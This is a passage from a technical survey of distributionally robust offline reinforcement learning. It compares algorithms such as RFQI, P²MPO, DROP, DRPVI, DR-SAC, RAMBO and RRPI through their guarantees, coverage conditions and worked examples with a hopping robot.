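The maximum over next actions in the FQI target includes actions that never appear in the log in similar states, and the network's values for these actions are guesses. The maximum tends to select guesses that are too high, and later rounds build on them. To avoid this, BCQ trains a generative model, a variational autoencoder, to produce actions like those in the log. BCQ then takes the maximum only over actions from this model, each shifted slightly by a small additional network.

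One iteration of the implemented RFQI goes as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 transitions from the log and train the generative model on their actions.
2. For each next state, sample several candidate actions from the model and shift each by at most a fixed amount.
3. Score each candidate with two Q-networks, as 0.75 times the lower estimate plus 0.25 times the higher one, and take the best score as the next-state value.
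4. Train the dual network $g$ on these values with the dual loss.
5. Compute the robust targets with $g$ and train both Q-networks on them.
6. Train the shifting network to increase the value that the first Q-network gives to the candidate actions.
7. Move slow copies of the networks, which supply the scores and shifts for the next-state values, 0.5% of the way towards the current ones.

The algorithm differs from the ordinary FQI that Panaganti and colleagues use for comparison only in training $g$ and using robust targets. The Q-networks have two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and the dual network has two layers of 64. Training takes 500,000 iterations at $\gamma=0.99$, or about 500 passes through a log of a million transitions. Panaganti and colleagues chose the radius for each task by a grid search between 0.2 and 0.6.

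The theorem does not apply to this program, because it does not cover continuous actions or dependent records from a single run. It also assumes that each regression finds the best function in its class, whereas the program adjusts its networks a little on each minibatch, so $g$ is always fitted to a Q-function that is still changing. This may be fairly harmless, since an outdated cap makes the worst-case estimate too low on average rather than too high. The program also makes its estimates more cautious by weighting the lower of its two Q-networks' values more heavily, which has nothing to do with changed dynamics. If their estimates for an action are 10 and 6, for example, the program uses 7.

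The restriction on candidate actions is a larger departure, because it changes which policy the program looks for. The theorem compares RFQI's policy with the best robust policy overall, but the program can at most find the best policy among those whose actions roughly match the logged ones. If the laboratory controller almost always made long hops, the generative model will rarely produce a short one, even if short hops are much safer with a stiff knee. An action that makes up 1% of the records in some posture would appear among ten candidates only about one time in ten.

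Under the theorem's coverage assumption, the restriction would be unnecessary, because the log would contain enough records of every action to estimate its value. Real logs have too few records of some actions, so practical algorithms need a similar restriction. The theorem's version of RFQI has no safeguard against this lack of data, because it omits the pessimism penalty that lets DRVI-LCB work with data covering a single good policy. The generative model in the implemented version partly compensates for the missing penalty, but there is no proof of how well the resulting policy performs.

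## Guarantees for large state spaces when the data cover only part of them

The theorem for RFQI allows any number of states but requires data that cover what every policy would visit, including dangerous policies. People usually work offline to avoid running such policies. According to the DRQI paper by Panaganti and colleagues, most early theory of ordinary offline learning required the same coverage. Later work used pessimism and needed coverage of only one good policy.

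Shi and Chi's DRVI-LCB has a guarantee for robust learning that requires the data to cover only the state-action pairs the best robust policy visits under any kernel in the ambiguity set. But its penalty is based on how many times each pair appears in the data, and these counts carry no information in a continuous state space.

### Double pessimism

*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the counts with a set of candidate models. Its algorithm, P²MPO, is for tasks that last $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a log of $n$ independent runs. The user supplies a class of transition kernels, such as all those a certain neural network can represent, and this class must contain the nominal kernel.

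P²MPO first finds the kernel $\hat P$ in the class that makes the logged transitions most likely. It then keeps every kernel $P$ in the class whose predictions on the logged pairs are close to those of $\hat P$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)-P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\big\|_1^2\le\xi.$$

It does this for each of the $H$ steps. The threshold $\xi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of kernels that remain and $\mathcal P(P)$ the ball of radius $\rho$ around a kernel $P$. The algorithm returns the policy that solves

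$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal C}\ \min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal P(P)}\ \mathbb E_{\pi,\tilde P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H r_h\Big].$$

The minimum over $\mathcal C$ accounts for limited data, and the minimum over the ball accounts for changed dynamics. Suppose the log is consistent with either 10% or 15% of long hops ending in a fall instead of a clean landing. The minimum over $\mathcal C$ is attained at 15%, which lowers the mean next value from 8.2 to 7.7. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the minimum over the ball lowers it further to 6.7. As the log grows, the candidates converge to the nominal kernel and the worst case rises to 7.2, but no higher.

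Counts are unnecessary because the candidates agree only where there are data. Elsewhere they can differ widely, and a policy that depends on postures missing from the data is assigned the lowest value it has under any candidate.

The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient,

$$C=\max_{h,\;P\in\mathcal P(P^o)}\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\mathrm b}_h}\left[\left(\frac{d^\star_{P,h}(s,a)}{d^{\mathrm b}_h(s,a)}\right)^2\right],$$

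where $d^\star_{P,h}$ describes the best robust policy's visits at step $h$ under kernel $P$, and $d^{\mathrm b}_h$ describes the log at that step. This is the average, over the policy's own visits, of the ratio between the two. If the policy spends 20% of its visits with the stiffest knee on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the log, that pair adds $0.2\times200=40$ to the coefficient. A pair with the same ratio that accounts for only 0.02% of the visits adds 0.04.

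For total variation sets, Blanchet and colleagues' bound implies that about

$$n\approx\frac{C\,H^4\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value, where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the model class.

As with DRVI-LCB, the returned policy's robust value falls short of the best robust policy's by at most the amount that the algorithm underestimates the latter. We can bound this amount by following the best robust policy step by step. At each step, a candidate's worst-case prediction differs from the nominal kernel's by an error that is small on average over the log. These errors add up along the policy's path under a worst-case kernel, so the log has to cover visits under changed dynamics. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts the average over the log into a bound on the average along that path, with an extra factor of $\sqrt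 C$.

The amount of data needed depends on the model class. For a finite problem without further structure, $\log\mathcal N$ is about $S^2A$. With 100 states, four actions, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $C=1$, the formula gives $1.6\times10^9$ runs. Structure can greatly reduce this number. If the state consists of six variables with ten values each, and each variable's next value depends on only two variables and the action, a version of P²MPO for such factored problems replaces $S^2=10^{12}$ with 36,000, but the adversary in this version can only change each variable's distribution separately.

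Blanchet and colleagues also cover neural networks, but only very wide two-layer ones, which behave almost like linear functions during training. The required number of hidden units grows with $n^4$, where $n$ is the number of logged runs. With 1,000 runs, the network needs around a trillion units per input if the weights may move a distance of 1 from their starting values.

The procedure is also hard to compute. The ball around one candidate is rectangular, so dynamic programming can find a policy's worst case for that candidate. The set $\mathcal C$ is not rectangular, because it limits the error averaged over the whole log, so a candidate with a larger error at take-off must have a smaller one at landing. The minimum over $\mathcal C$ therefore does not split into separate steps. Panaganti and colleagues raise the same problem with an ordinary offline method by Uehara and Sun (2021), which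 takes a similar minimum over models and has no tractable implementation. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that P²MPO is not practical because it relies on strong oracles, subroutines that are assumed to solve the hard optimization.

### Transition kernels built from features

Linear models make the computation manageable. They assume that every action leads to a mixture of the same $d$ distributions over next states:

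$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s'),\qquad \phi_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\phi_i=1.$$

The weights $\phi_i(s,a)$ are known features of the state and action, and the distributions $\mu_i$, called factors, are unknown. The reward must also be linear in the features.

For example, a hop could end in a soft or a hard landing. A soft landing is clean with probability 0.9 and a stumble with probability 0.1. A hard landing is clean with probability 0.4, a stumble with probability 0.35 and a fall with probability 0.25. A long hop with weights of 0.6 on a soft landing and 0.4 on a hard one then has the familiar probabilities of 0.7 for a clean landing, 0.2 for a stumble and 0.1 for a fall. A gentler hop might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

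Under feature-wise rectangularity, which most papers call $d$-rectangularity, the adversary changes each factor within its own ball of radius $\rho$. If it makes hard landings worse, this affects every hop in proportion to the hop's weight on hard landings. This resembles the effect of a stiff knee more closely than separate changes to each state-action pair would. Liu and Xu add that balls around individual pairs may contain transitions that could never happen, which makes the policies too conservative.

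The feature-wise structure also keeps the robust update linear. Since the weights are never negative, the worst version of a factor is the same for every action, so

$$r(s,a)+\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,(\theta_i+\nu_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the reward weight of factor $i$ and $\nu_i$ is the worst mean of $V$ over that factor's ball. Balls around individual pairs don't have this property. At $\rho=0.5$, with next states worth 10, 6 and 0, the worst case is 4.6 for a soft landing and 1.5 for a hard one. A linear function would have to give the long hop $0.6\times4.6+0.4\times1.5=3.36$, but the worst case over a ball around the long hop's own distribution is 3.2.

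*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) notes that common function classes are not closed under robust Bellman operators, which makes approximation error difficult to control. RFQI's theorem has to assume approximate completeness to rule out this problem. In the linear model with feature-wise balls, completeness follows from the model's structure.

The structure is a strong assumption, however, because the features must be known in advance and describe the dynamics exactly. A linear model also needs at least one factor for each outcome that occurs with certainty. A robot with little randomness in its motion lands in a slightly different posture after almost every hop, so its model could need as many factors as there are postures.

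### Regression with a penalty for each factor

Two groups independently developed nearly the same algorithm for total variation sets. Liu and Xu call theirs DRPVI, and Wang, Shi and Chi call theirs DROP (*Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, 2024). Both algorithms work backwards from the last step of the task.

At each step, the algorithm caps the estimated next-state values at a level $\eta$ and fits them to the features by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small extra term that keeps the coefficients from growing too large. The $i$-th coefficient, $\hat z_i(\eta)$, estimates the mean capped value under factor $i$. The total variation dual then gives the factor's worst case:

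$$\hat\nu_i=\max_\eta\big\{\hat z_i(\eta)-\rho\,(\eta-V_{\min})\big\}.$$

This takes $d$ one-dimensional searches, regardless of the number of states. Liu and Xu suggest a general-purpose search routine for this step. With a fail state, there is no need to search for $V_{\min}$. The estimated expression is piecewise linear in $\eta$, with corners only at the estimated values of logged next states, so checking those values and the two ends of the range would also give the exact maximum.

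The algorithm then subtracts a penalty:

$$b(s,a)=\beta\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{ii}},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\tau}\phi(s_\tau,a_\tau)\,\phi(s_\tau,a_\tau)^\top,$$

where $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d\,H$. If every record involved a single factor, $\Lambda_{ii}$ would be one more than the number of records for factor $i$, and the penalty would again depend on counts. Records with mixed factors make the penalty larger, since the regression has to separate the factors.

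This separation is the main difference from ordinary linear offline learning. Suppose the log holds 10,000 hops, all with weights 0.6 and 0.4. For such a hop, the term $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ in an ordinary penalty is 0.01 and keeps shrinking as more of these hops are logged. The corresponding sum in the robust penalty is 0.67 and hardly changes.

The robust penalty should stay large in this case. We can learn from the log that the hop leads to a mixture of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but not which factors make up the mixture. If soft and hard landings both had exactly these probabilities, the worst case at $\rho=0.5$ would be 3.2 instead of 3.36, and we couldn't tell the two possibilities apart from any number of identical hops.

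The coverage condition has to reflect this. Wang and colleagues compare how strongly the best robust policy uses each factor, under every kernel in the set, with how well the log determines that factor. In the example, their coefficient, $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$, is infinite even if the best policy generated all 10,000 hops, although they say that it intuitively decreases as the log contains more expert data. A log from one good controller is enough only if the controller's actions vary enough to separate the factors it uses. Panaganti and colleagues also set a condition for each feature in the linear version of DRQI, which protects only against estimation error.

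### Rates in feature dimension and horizon

Liu and Xu and Wang and colleagues prove bounds of the same form. Apart from constants and logarithms, the gap to the best robust value is at most

$$\beta\,\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi^\star,P}\left[\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s_h,a_h)\sqrt{(\Lambda_h^{-1})_{ii}}\right],$$

which is the sum of the penalties that the best robust policy meets under the least favourable kernel. If a log of $K$ runs covers all factors about equally well, each square root is about $\sqrt{d/K}$. The weights add up to 1 and there are $H$ steps, so the gap is about $dH^2/\sqrt K$, and a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs.

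Liu and Xu assume such full coverage. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound of $C_{\mathrm{rob}}\,d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs for partial coverage. Blanchet and colleagues' earlier bound for the same linear problem was $C_1d^4H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The coefficient $C_1$ can be up to $d$ times smaller than $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$, so the newer bound is lower by at least a factor of $d$. With ten factors, ten steps, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and both coefficients equal to 1, the number of runs required drops from $4\times10^8$ to $4\times10^6$. Including the constants and logarithms from Wang and colleagues' theorem raises the second figure to roughly $10^{12}$. Their paper contains no experiments that show how many runs DROP needs in practice.

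Wang and colleagues' theorem also sets a minimum log size, which is inversely proportional to the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair at any step of the log. If a million pairs are equally likely, this minimum is at least a million runs, and it becomes infinite when the states are continuous. Blanchet and colleagues call a similar dependence in the bounds for KL sets problematic for infinite state spaces. So the theorem still depends on the number of states, although its main term depends only on the number of features. Liu and Xu's theorems have no such minimum, but they require the log to cover every factor, whether or not a good policy uses it.

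Both groups then improve their algorithms with variance estimates. They use one part of the log to estimate how much the next-state value varies for each state-action pair, then run the regression on the other part, giving more weight to records with predictable outcomes. Robustness helps because a total variation adversary narrows the range of values, as Shi and colleagues found for finite problems. Liu and Xu show that over $H$ steps the robust values of any two states differ by at most $(1-(1-\rho)^H)/\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$ this bound stays below 10 for any $H$, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to $H$.

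Their variance-weighted algorithm, VA-DRPVI, reduces the gap to about $dH\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt K$. For ten factors, 100 steps, $\rho=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=5$, this formula would lower the requirement from $4\times10^8$ runs to $4\times10^6$, but the theorem applies only after about $d^3H^6$ runs, which is $10^{15}$ here, even with the best possible coverage. By then both formulas give a gap far below 5, so the theorem establishes the faster rate only for very small errors. The variance-weighted version of DROP needs a similar minimum number of runs, and its theorem also requires $\sqrt d\ge H$, which means at least 10,000 features for a task of 100 steps.

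### What minimax optimal means here

An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other algorithm can do better on the hardest problems of a given kind. Liu and Xu support this claim for VA-DRPVI with what they describe as the first lower bound for robust offline learning with linear models. For radii up to 0.75 and logs of more than about $d^6$ runs, they construct a family of problems on which the gap of any algorithm is at least a constant times

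$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{\pi^\star,P}\left[\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s_h,a_h)\sqrt{(\Sigma_h^{-1})_{ii}}\right],$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the variance-weighted version of $\Lambda_h$. The upper bound for VA-DRPVI is the same expression multiplied by about $\sqrt d$. The match is therefore not exact, and in terms of data the remaining factor is about $d$. For DRPVI, the two bounds differ by about $\sqrt d\,H$.

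The proof uses Assouad's method, which constructs many problems that differ only in a list of hidden signs and shows that the logged data are too noisy to reveal most of them. The method works if each wrong sign adds separately to the loss. Taking the worst case over kernels normally prevents this, so Liu and Xu had to design problems in which the adversary's effect has a simple form.

They infer from this result that a good robust policy needs data that cover the whole ambiguity set, while ordinary learning needs coverage only under the nominal kernel. The lower bound proves this only for the constructed family of problems. Because of the fail state, for example, RFQI's proof requires coverage only under the nominal kernel.

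In all of Liu and Xu's problems, including those in the lower bound, the logged data cover every factor. They conjecture that if changed dynamics lead to entirely new states, a policy learned from the nominal environment could be arbitrarily bad.

### KL sets and the exponential factor

Ma and colleagues (2022) were the first to combine linear models with feature-wise balls, and they used KL divergence. Their algorithm fits $e^{-V/\lambda}$ to the features and then takes the logarithm of each coefficient. The logarithm can magnify errors exponentially, as in the early KL bounds for finite problems. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the exponential term in Ma and colleagues' bound to this step.

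The KL version of P²MPO's guarantee has a similar factor, $e^{H/\underline\lambda}/\rho$. Its proof assumes that the best $\lambda$ in the dual is always at least $\underline\lambda$. At $H=10$, $\underline\lambda=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the KL version requires $5\times10^{10}$ times as many runs as the total variation version.

Researchers disagree about how restrictive this kind of assumption is. Blanchet and colleagues call theirs a mild regularity condition. Liu and Xu consider Ma and colleagues' version ambiguous and possibly too strong to be realistic. The dual gives some support to the concern that it is too strong, since the best $\lambda$ is zero when the radius is large or an action has only one possible outcome. Liu and Xu also report technical flaws in the proofs of Ma and colleagues' main lemmas and theorems.

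For finite problems, Shi and Chi's bound avoids the exponential term but depends on the smallest transition probability, which has no useful counterpart in a continuous space. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether a bound with function approximation can avoid both the exponential term and this dependence.

### Divergence regularization in linear models

Tang, Liu and Xu (2024) and Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024) use divergence regularization instead of a fixed radius. In the linear model, the adversary's penalty for changing each factor is proportional to that factor's weight.

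For total variation with a fail state, the worst case for factor $i$ is then the mean of $\min(V,\lambda)$ under $\mu_i$. Because the cap is the same for all factors, the weighted sum of these means is the nominal mean of $\min(V,\lambda)$ for that action. A single ridge regression estimates it without searching over caps. The regression also doesn't have to separate the factors, so the log of 10,000 identical hops is enough to evaluate that hop, even though it left the fixed-radius problem undetermined.

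With general function approximation, the same simplification removes RFQI's second regression and the need to assume dual realizability. The Q-function class must still be approximately complete, now under the capped update.

The gain for KL is smaller because the regularized value is $-\lambda\sum_i\phi_i\log\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[e^{-V/\lambda}]$, so the algorithm still has to separate the factors and take logarithms. But the user now chooses $\lambda$, so there is no need to assume a lower limit on it, and the user can partly control the exponential factor. With values of up to 10, $e^{10/\lambda}$ is about 22,000 at $\lambda=1$ and 2.7 at $\lambda=10$. However, a larger $\lambda$ also penalizes the adversary's changes more heavily, which makes the policy less robust.

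### Double pessimism without a model

P²MPO has to search through transition models. In *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025) apply a double-pessimism principle without learning a model. They lower their value estimates to account for both limited data and changed dynamics, and aim to remove earlier methods' trade-off between robustness and the ability to handle large environments. They prove a sample complexity bound for ambiguity sets that limit the change in transition probabilities in an $\ell_\alpha$ norm.

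Such sets suit model-free learning, as a short calculation shows. If we ignore the requirement that probabilities be non-negative, the worst case over an $\ell_\alpha$ ball of radius $\rho$ is

$$\mathbb E_p[V]-\rho\,\min_w\|V-w\|_{\beta},\qquad \frac1\alpha+\frac1\beta=1.$$

The subtracted term depends on the state values but not on the nominal probabilities. The single next state logged in each record therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the whole expression, which avoids the double-sampling problem of KL sets. In the three-outcome example with $\alpha=2$ and $\rho=0.1$, the term is 0.71, which lowers the mean from 8.2 to 7.49.

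Ignoring the non-negativity requirement can only make the result more cautious. The added caution may be considerable in a large state space, because the norm for $\alpha=2$ sums deviations over all states, including those that the transition could never reach.

Other recent work changes the problem instead of weakening the offline assumptions. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* needs neither linear structure nor offline coverage, but its learner collects its own data by acting in the environment. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses logged data and a distributionally robust estimator, but chooses the radius $\rho$ to set a confidence level for estimation error. The bound therefore doesn't cover changes in the dynamics, such as a stiffer knee joint. For a log of length $T$, the estimator gives a lower bound that exceeds the policy's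 true value with probability of about $e^{-\rho T}$, and no other admissible estimator with the same failure rate gives a less conservative bound.

The table lists the results for balls of fixed radius, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The entries for DRPVI and VA-DRPVI assume that the offline data cover all features about equally well.

| Method | Setting and divergence | What the log must cover | Runs for a gap of $\varepsilon$ | Computation |
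|---|---|---|---|---|
| P²MPO | General model class, total variation | Best robust policy under every kernel in the set | $CH^4\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ | Needs an assumed solver |
| P²MPO | General model class, KL | The same, and $\lambda\ge\underline\lambda$ in the dual | $CH^4e^{2H/\underline\lambda}\log\mathcal N/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Needs an assumed solver |
| P²MPO | Linear, total variation | Each feature that the best robust policy uses | $C_1d^4H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | Needs an assumed solver |
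| Ma and colleagues | Linear, KL | Best robust policy | Exponential in $H$; proof disputed | Ridge regression and a search over $\lambda$ |
| DROP | Linear, total variation | Each feature that the best robust policy uses | $C_{\mathrm{rob}}d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | Ridge regression and $d$ searches per step |
| DRPVI | Linear, total variation | Every feature | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | Ridge regression and $d$ searches per step |
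| VA-DRPVI | Linear, total variation | Every feature | $d^2H^2\min\{1/\rho,H\}^2/\varepsilon^2$, after about $d^3H^6$ runs | The same, with variance weights |

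## Model-based and actor-critic algorithms with neural networks

The methods with guarantees for partial coverage need either known features or a solver that does not exist in practice. Algorithms for continuous control use neural networks instead and give up most of the guarantees. RFQI, as implemented, is one of these, but it never models the dynamics. The algorithms below learn a transition model from the log and build an ambiguity set from it. What such a set protects against depends on where it is centred, how its size is chosen, and whether it represents uncertainty about the logged environment or a real change after logging.

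### DR-SAC: a KL ball around a learned kernel

Distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC), by Cui and colleagues, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. An actor-critic algorithm trains a critic network to estimate Q-values and an actor network to choose actions with high estimates. RFQI instead finds such actions by sampling and scoring candidates.

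"Soft" refers to a bonus for acting randomly. The value of a state under policy $\pi$ becomes

$$V(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. For given Q-values, the best soft policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. If a short hop has a robust value of 7.12 and a long hop one of 7, then at $\alpha=0.12$, the initial temperature in Cui and colleagues' experiments, the policy chooses the short hop 73% of the time.

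DR-SAC replaces the expected next value in the critic's update with the worst case over a KL ball, which it computes through the dual by searching over $\lambda$. Cui and colleagues prove that repeating this update for a fixed policy converges to that policy's robust soft value. They also prove that moving to the policy proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$ never lowers the robust Q-value of any state-action pair. Alternating the two steps therefore converges to the best robust soft policy. The proof assumes exact expectations under the nominal kernel and finitely many actions, which keep the randomness bonus bounded. It does not establish how many logged transitions the algorithm needs.

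The rest of DR-SAC makes these steps possible with continuous actions and an unknown kernel. A neural network $g(s,a)$ supplies $\lambda$ for all state-action pairs at once, much as RFQI's dual network supplies the cap. On a pendulum swing-up task, training took 4.7 minutes with this network and 260 minutes with a separate numerical search for every pair. DR-SAC trains the network with only five gradient steps per update, while RFQI uses 1,000.

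Because the KL dual has the double-sampling problem, Cui and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on the logged transitions. It generates next states, unlike RFQI's autoencoder, which generates actions. During training, an encoder compresses each next state into a few latent numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the next state from those numbers, $s$ and $a$. The algorithm can then generate any number of next states for a state-action pair by feeding the decoder that pair and random latent numbers.

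Sampling more next states reduces the double-sampling error but doesn't remove it. For the hop with next-state values 10, 6 and 0, the correct KL worst case at $\rho=0.34$ was 5.13, while estimates from single next states averaged 6.5. With ten next states from a perfect generator and $\lambda=5$, the estimates would average about 5.4.

In practice, the generator also makes errors, and these carry over to the KL ball. If the autoencoder never generates a fall, no distribution in the ball gives falls any probability, even if the logged data contain them. If the logged system is deterministic, any spread in the generated next states is modelling error, and the worst case is taken over those errors.

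An appendix to the DR-SAC paper bounds the loss from using an estimated kernel. The bound assumes that the estimate can produce exactly the same next states as the nominal kernel and lies within a small KL distance of it. The bound contains the factor $e^{V_{\max}/\underline\lambda}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\underline\lambda$ is at most 1/2. With values up to 10, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=0.1$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 would require a KL error below about $3\times10^{-25}$, which no autoencoder will achieve. The bound becomes infinite if the best $\lambda$ for some state-action pair is zero.

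DR-SAC trains several critics and uses the lowest estimate, which makes it more cautious where they disagree. Cui and colleagues use two or five critics, depending on the task. The method has no explicit penalty for sparse data and does not restrict the actor to logged actions. Their logs cover a fairly wide range of actions, because the controller that produced them acted at random 30% or 50% of the time. With a log from a careful laboratory controller, the critics would have to extrapolate much more.

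The ambiguity set is centred on the nominal kernel in the theory and on the autoencoder's estimate in the implementation. It represents real change in the dynamics after logging, since its radius doesn't depend on the length of the log. Cui and colleagues trained policies with several radii and kept the radius whose policy was most robust under perturbation, which gave values between 0.2 and 0.75. This method requires trial runs in altered environments, so someone who has only a log can't use it.

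Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, also base their method on a learned model. They fit a diffusion model, which generates a next state by removing noise step by step, to the offline transitions once and then leave it unchanged. The method works with total variation, KL, chi-square and Wasserstein uncertainty sets. Under coverage and smoothness conditions, they prove finite-sample bounds for continuous states and actions, which DR-SAC's convergence proof does not cover.

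Huang and colleagues treat the two sources of error separately. Their bounds contain a term for the error in the learned centre, and they describe the radius as a parameter of the problem, so they don't claim that the ball contains the nominal kernel. However, the method isn't purely offline, because in every round it runs the current policy in the logged environment to find out which state-action pairs the policy visits. It then trains the critic on those pairs, with next states from the diffusion model. For the hopper, this means running each intermediate policy on the laboratory robot.

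### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

An earlier line of work uses adversarial models for a different purpose. Model-based offline learning fits a model to the log and trains a policy on simulated transitions. The policy tends to exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that the hopper can lean far forward without falling, the policy will learn to lean forward.

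Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, counter this by changing the model during training so that it lowers the policy's value while still fitting the log. Their ambiguity set is of the same kind as P²MPO's set of candidate models. It contains every kernel whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting one, averaged over the logged pairs, is at most $\xi$. RAMBO approximates the policy with the best worst case over this set, which Uehara and Sun had analysed only in theory. It replaces the limit $\xi$ with a fixed weight $w$ and trains the model on the loss

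$$w\,V^\pi_P-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log P(s'_i,r_i\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The second term is the usual loss for fitting the model to the logged data. To reduce the first term, the program simulates the current policy in the model, then makes outcomes that are better than the critic's estimate less likely and worse ones more likely. This is policy-gradient training, except that the "actions" are next states and rewards, and training lowers the return.

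RAMBO first fits an ensemble of networks to the logged data. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. The algorithm then cycles through simulating runs of two or five steps from logged states, improving the policy with SAC on a mixture of logged and simulated transitions, and updating the model with the loss above.

A simplified calculation shows where the adversary has most effect. Suppose the model can set the outcome probabilities of each hop freely. Let $p$ be the logged distribution over next states and $v$ their values, measured in standard deviations from the mean, roughly as in RAMBO's normalization. The loss is then lowest at

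$$q(s')=\frac{p(s')}{c+k\,v(s')},\qquad k=w\times\frac{\text{share of the policy's simulated visits}}{\text{share of the log}},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Rigter and colleagues use $w=0.0003$ or $w=0$. With the first weight, a hop that is equally common in the log and in simulation has its fall probability raised from 10% to only 10.01%. If the hop is a thousand times as common in simulation as in the log, the fall probability rises to 26%. For hops that never occur in the log, nothing in the loss holds the adversary back, although a real network also carries over some of what it has learned from similar hops.

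RAMBO's ambiguity set is centred on the best-fitting model, and its effective size depends on $w$ and on how well the log covers the states and actions the policy visits. In this calculation the size does not depend on the length of the log, so recording ten times as many hops with the same controller would leave $k$ unchanged. The formal guarantee, however, requires $\xi$ to shrink as data accumulate. In some of the experiments, turning the adversary off by setting $w=0$ worked best.

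The set represents uncertainty about the logged environment. Rigter and colleagues assume that the data come from the environment in which the policy will be used. According to the theory they cite, the exact solution of the problem with the limit $\xi$ performs nearly as well in the logged environment as any policy whose states and actions the log covers. With high probability, the solution's worst-case value is also a lower bound on its true value. There is no proof that RAMBO's alternating updates find this solution.

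### A model that responds to the policy

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that alternating updates can be unstable, because each side treats the other as fixed. Their algorithm, ROMBRL, treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads and the model follows. If $J$ is the return, $\theta$ the policy's parameters, $\phi$ the model's, and $\mathcal L$ the model's loss, an early version of the policy update follows the direction

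$$\nabla_\theta J-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal L\big)^\top\big(\nabla^2_\phi\mathcal L\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J.$$

RAMBO's policy update corresponds to the first term. The second term estimates how a change in the policy will shift the worst model, and how that shift will affect the return. During training, the final version also adjusts the weight on the model's fit to keep the model within a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that such updates converge to a local solution if they start close enough to one.

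The correction can help only while the model has not yet become the worst one within a fixed limit, which may be most of the time in practice. Once it has, a small change in the policy affects the worst-case return only directly, by the envelope theorem. Substituting this case into the formulas for the final version makes the correction zero.

Chen and colleagues also point out that simulated runs become outdated as the model changes, and they add a way to reuse old runs safely. They write that RAMBO overlooks this problem, although Rigter and colleagues limit it by keeping only runs from recent iterations.

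ROMBRL's ambiguity set contains the models whose average KL distance from the best-fitting model, over the logged pairs, is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm m}$. The theory chooses $\varepsilon_{\mathrm m}$ so that the set contains the logged environment with high probability. For Gaussian models with $d$ state variables, the required size is of order

$$\frac{U d^2}{N}\log\frac{Ud}{\delta},$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the log and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. The result assumes that every logged pair recurs many times. In a real hopper's log almost every pair is new, so $U\approx N$. The assumption then fails, and the formula would not shrink with more data anyway.

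The set is therefore built to represent limited knowledge of the dynamics, and the theorem compares policies only in the logged environment. But Chen and colleagues motivate the set by robustness at deployment, and they test ROMBRL with noise added to the transitions, although they choose $\varepsilon_{\mathrm m}$ without reference to the amount of noise.

### RRPI: the worst member of an ensemble

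*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RRPI, which fits several Gaussian models to the logged data from different random starting weights. It then keeps them fixed instead of training them against the policy. Each critic update uses the model that gives the lowest value for the state-action pair being updated.

Suppose three models predict mean next values of 8.3, 8.2 and 7.9 for a familiar hop, and 9, 6 and 2 for an unfamiliar one. RRPI uses the lowest prediction for each, 7.9 for the first and 2 for the second. It needs no penalty term because the worst case is low wherever the models disagree.

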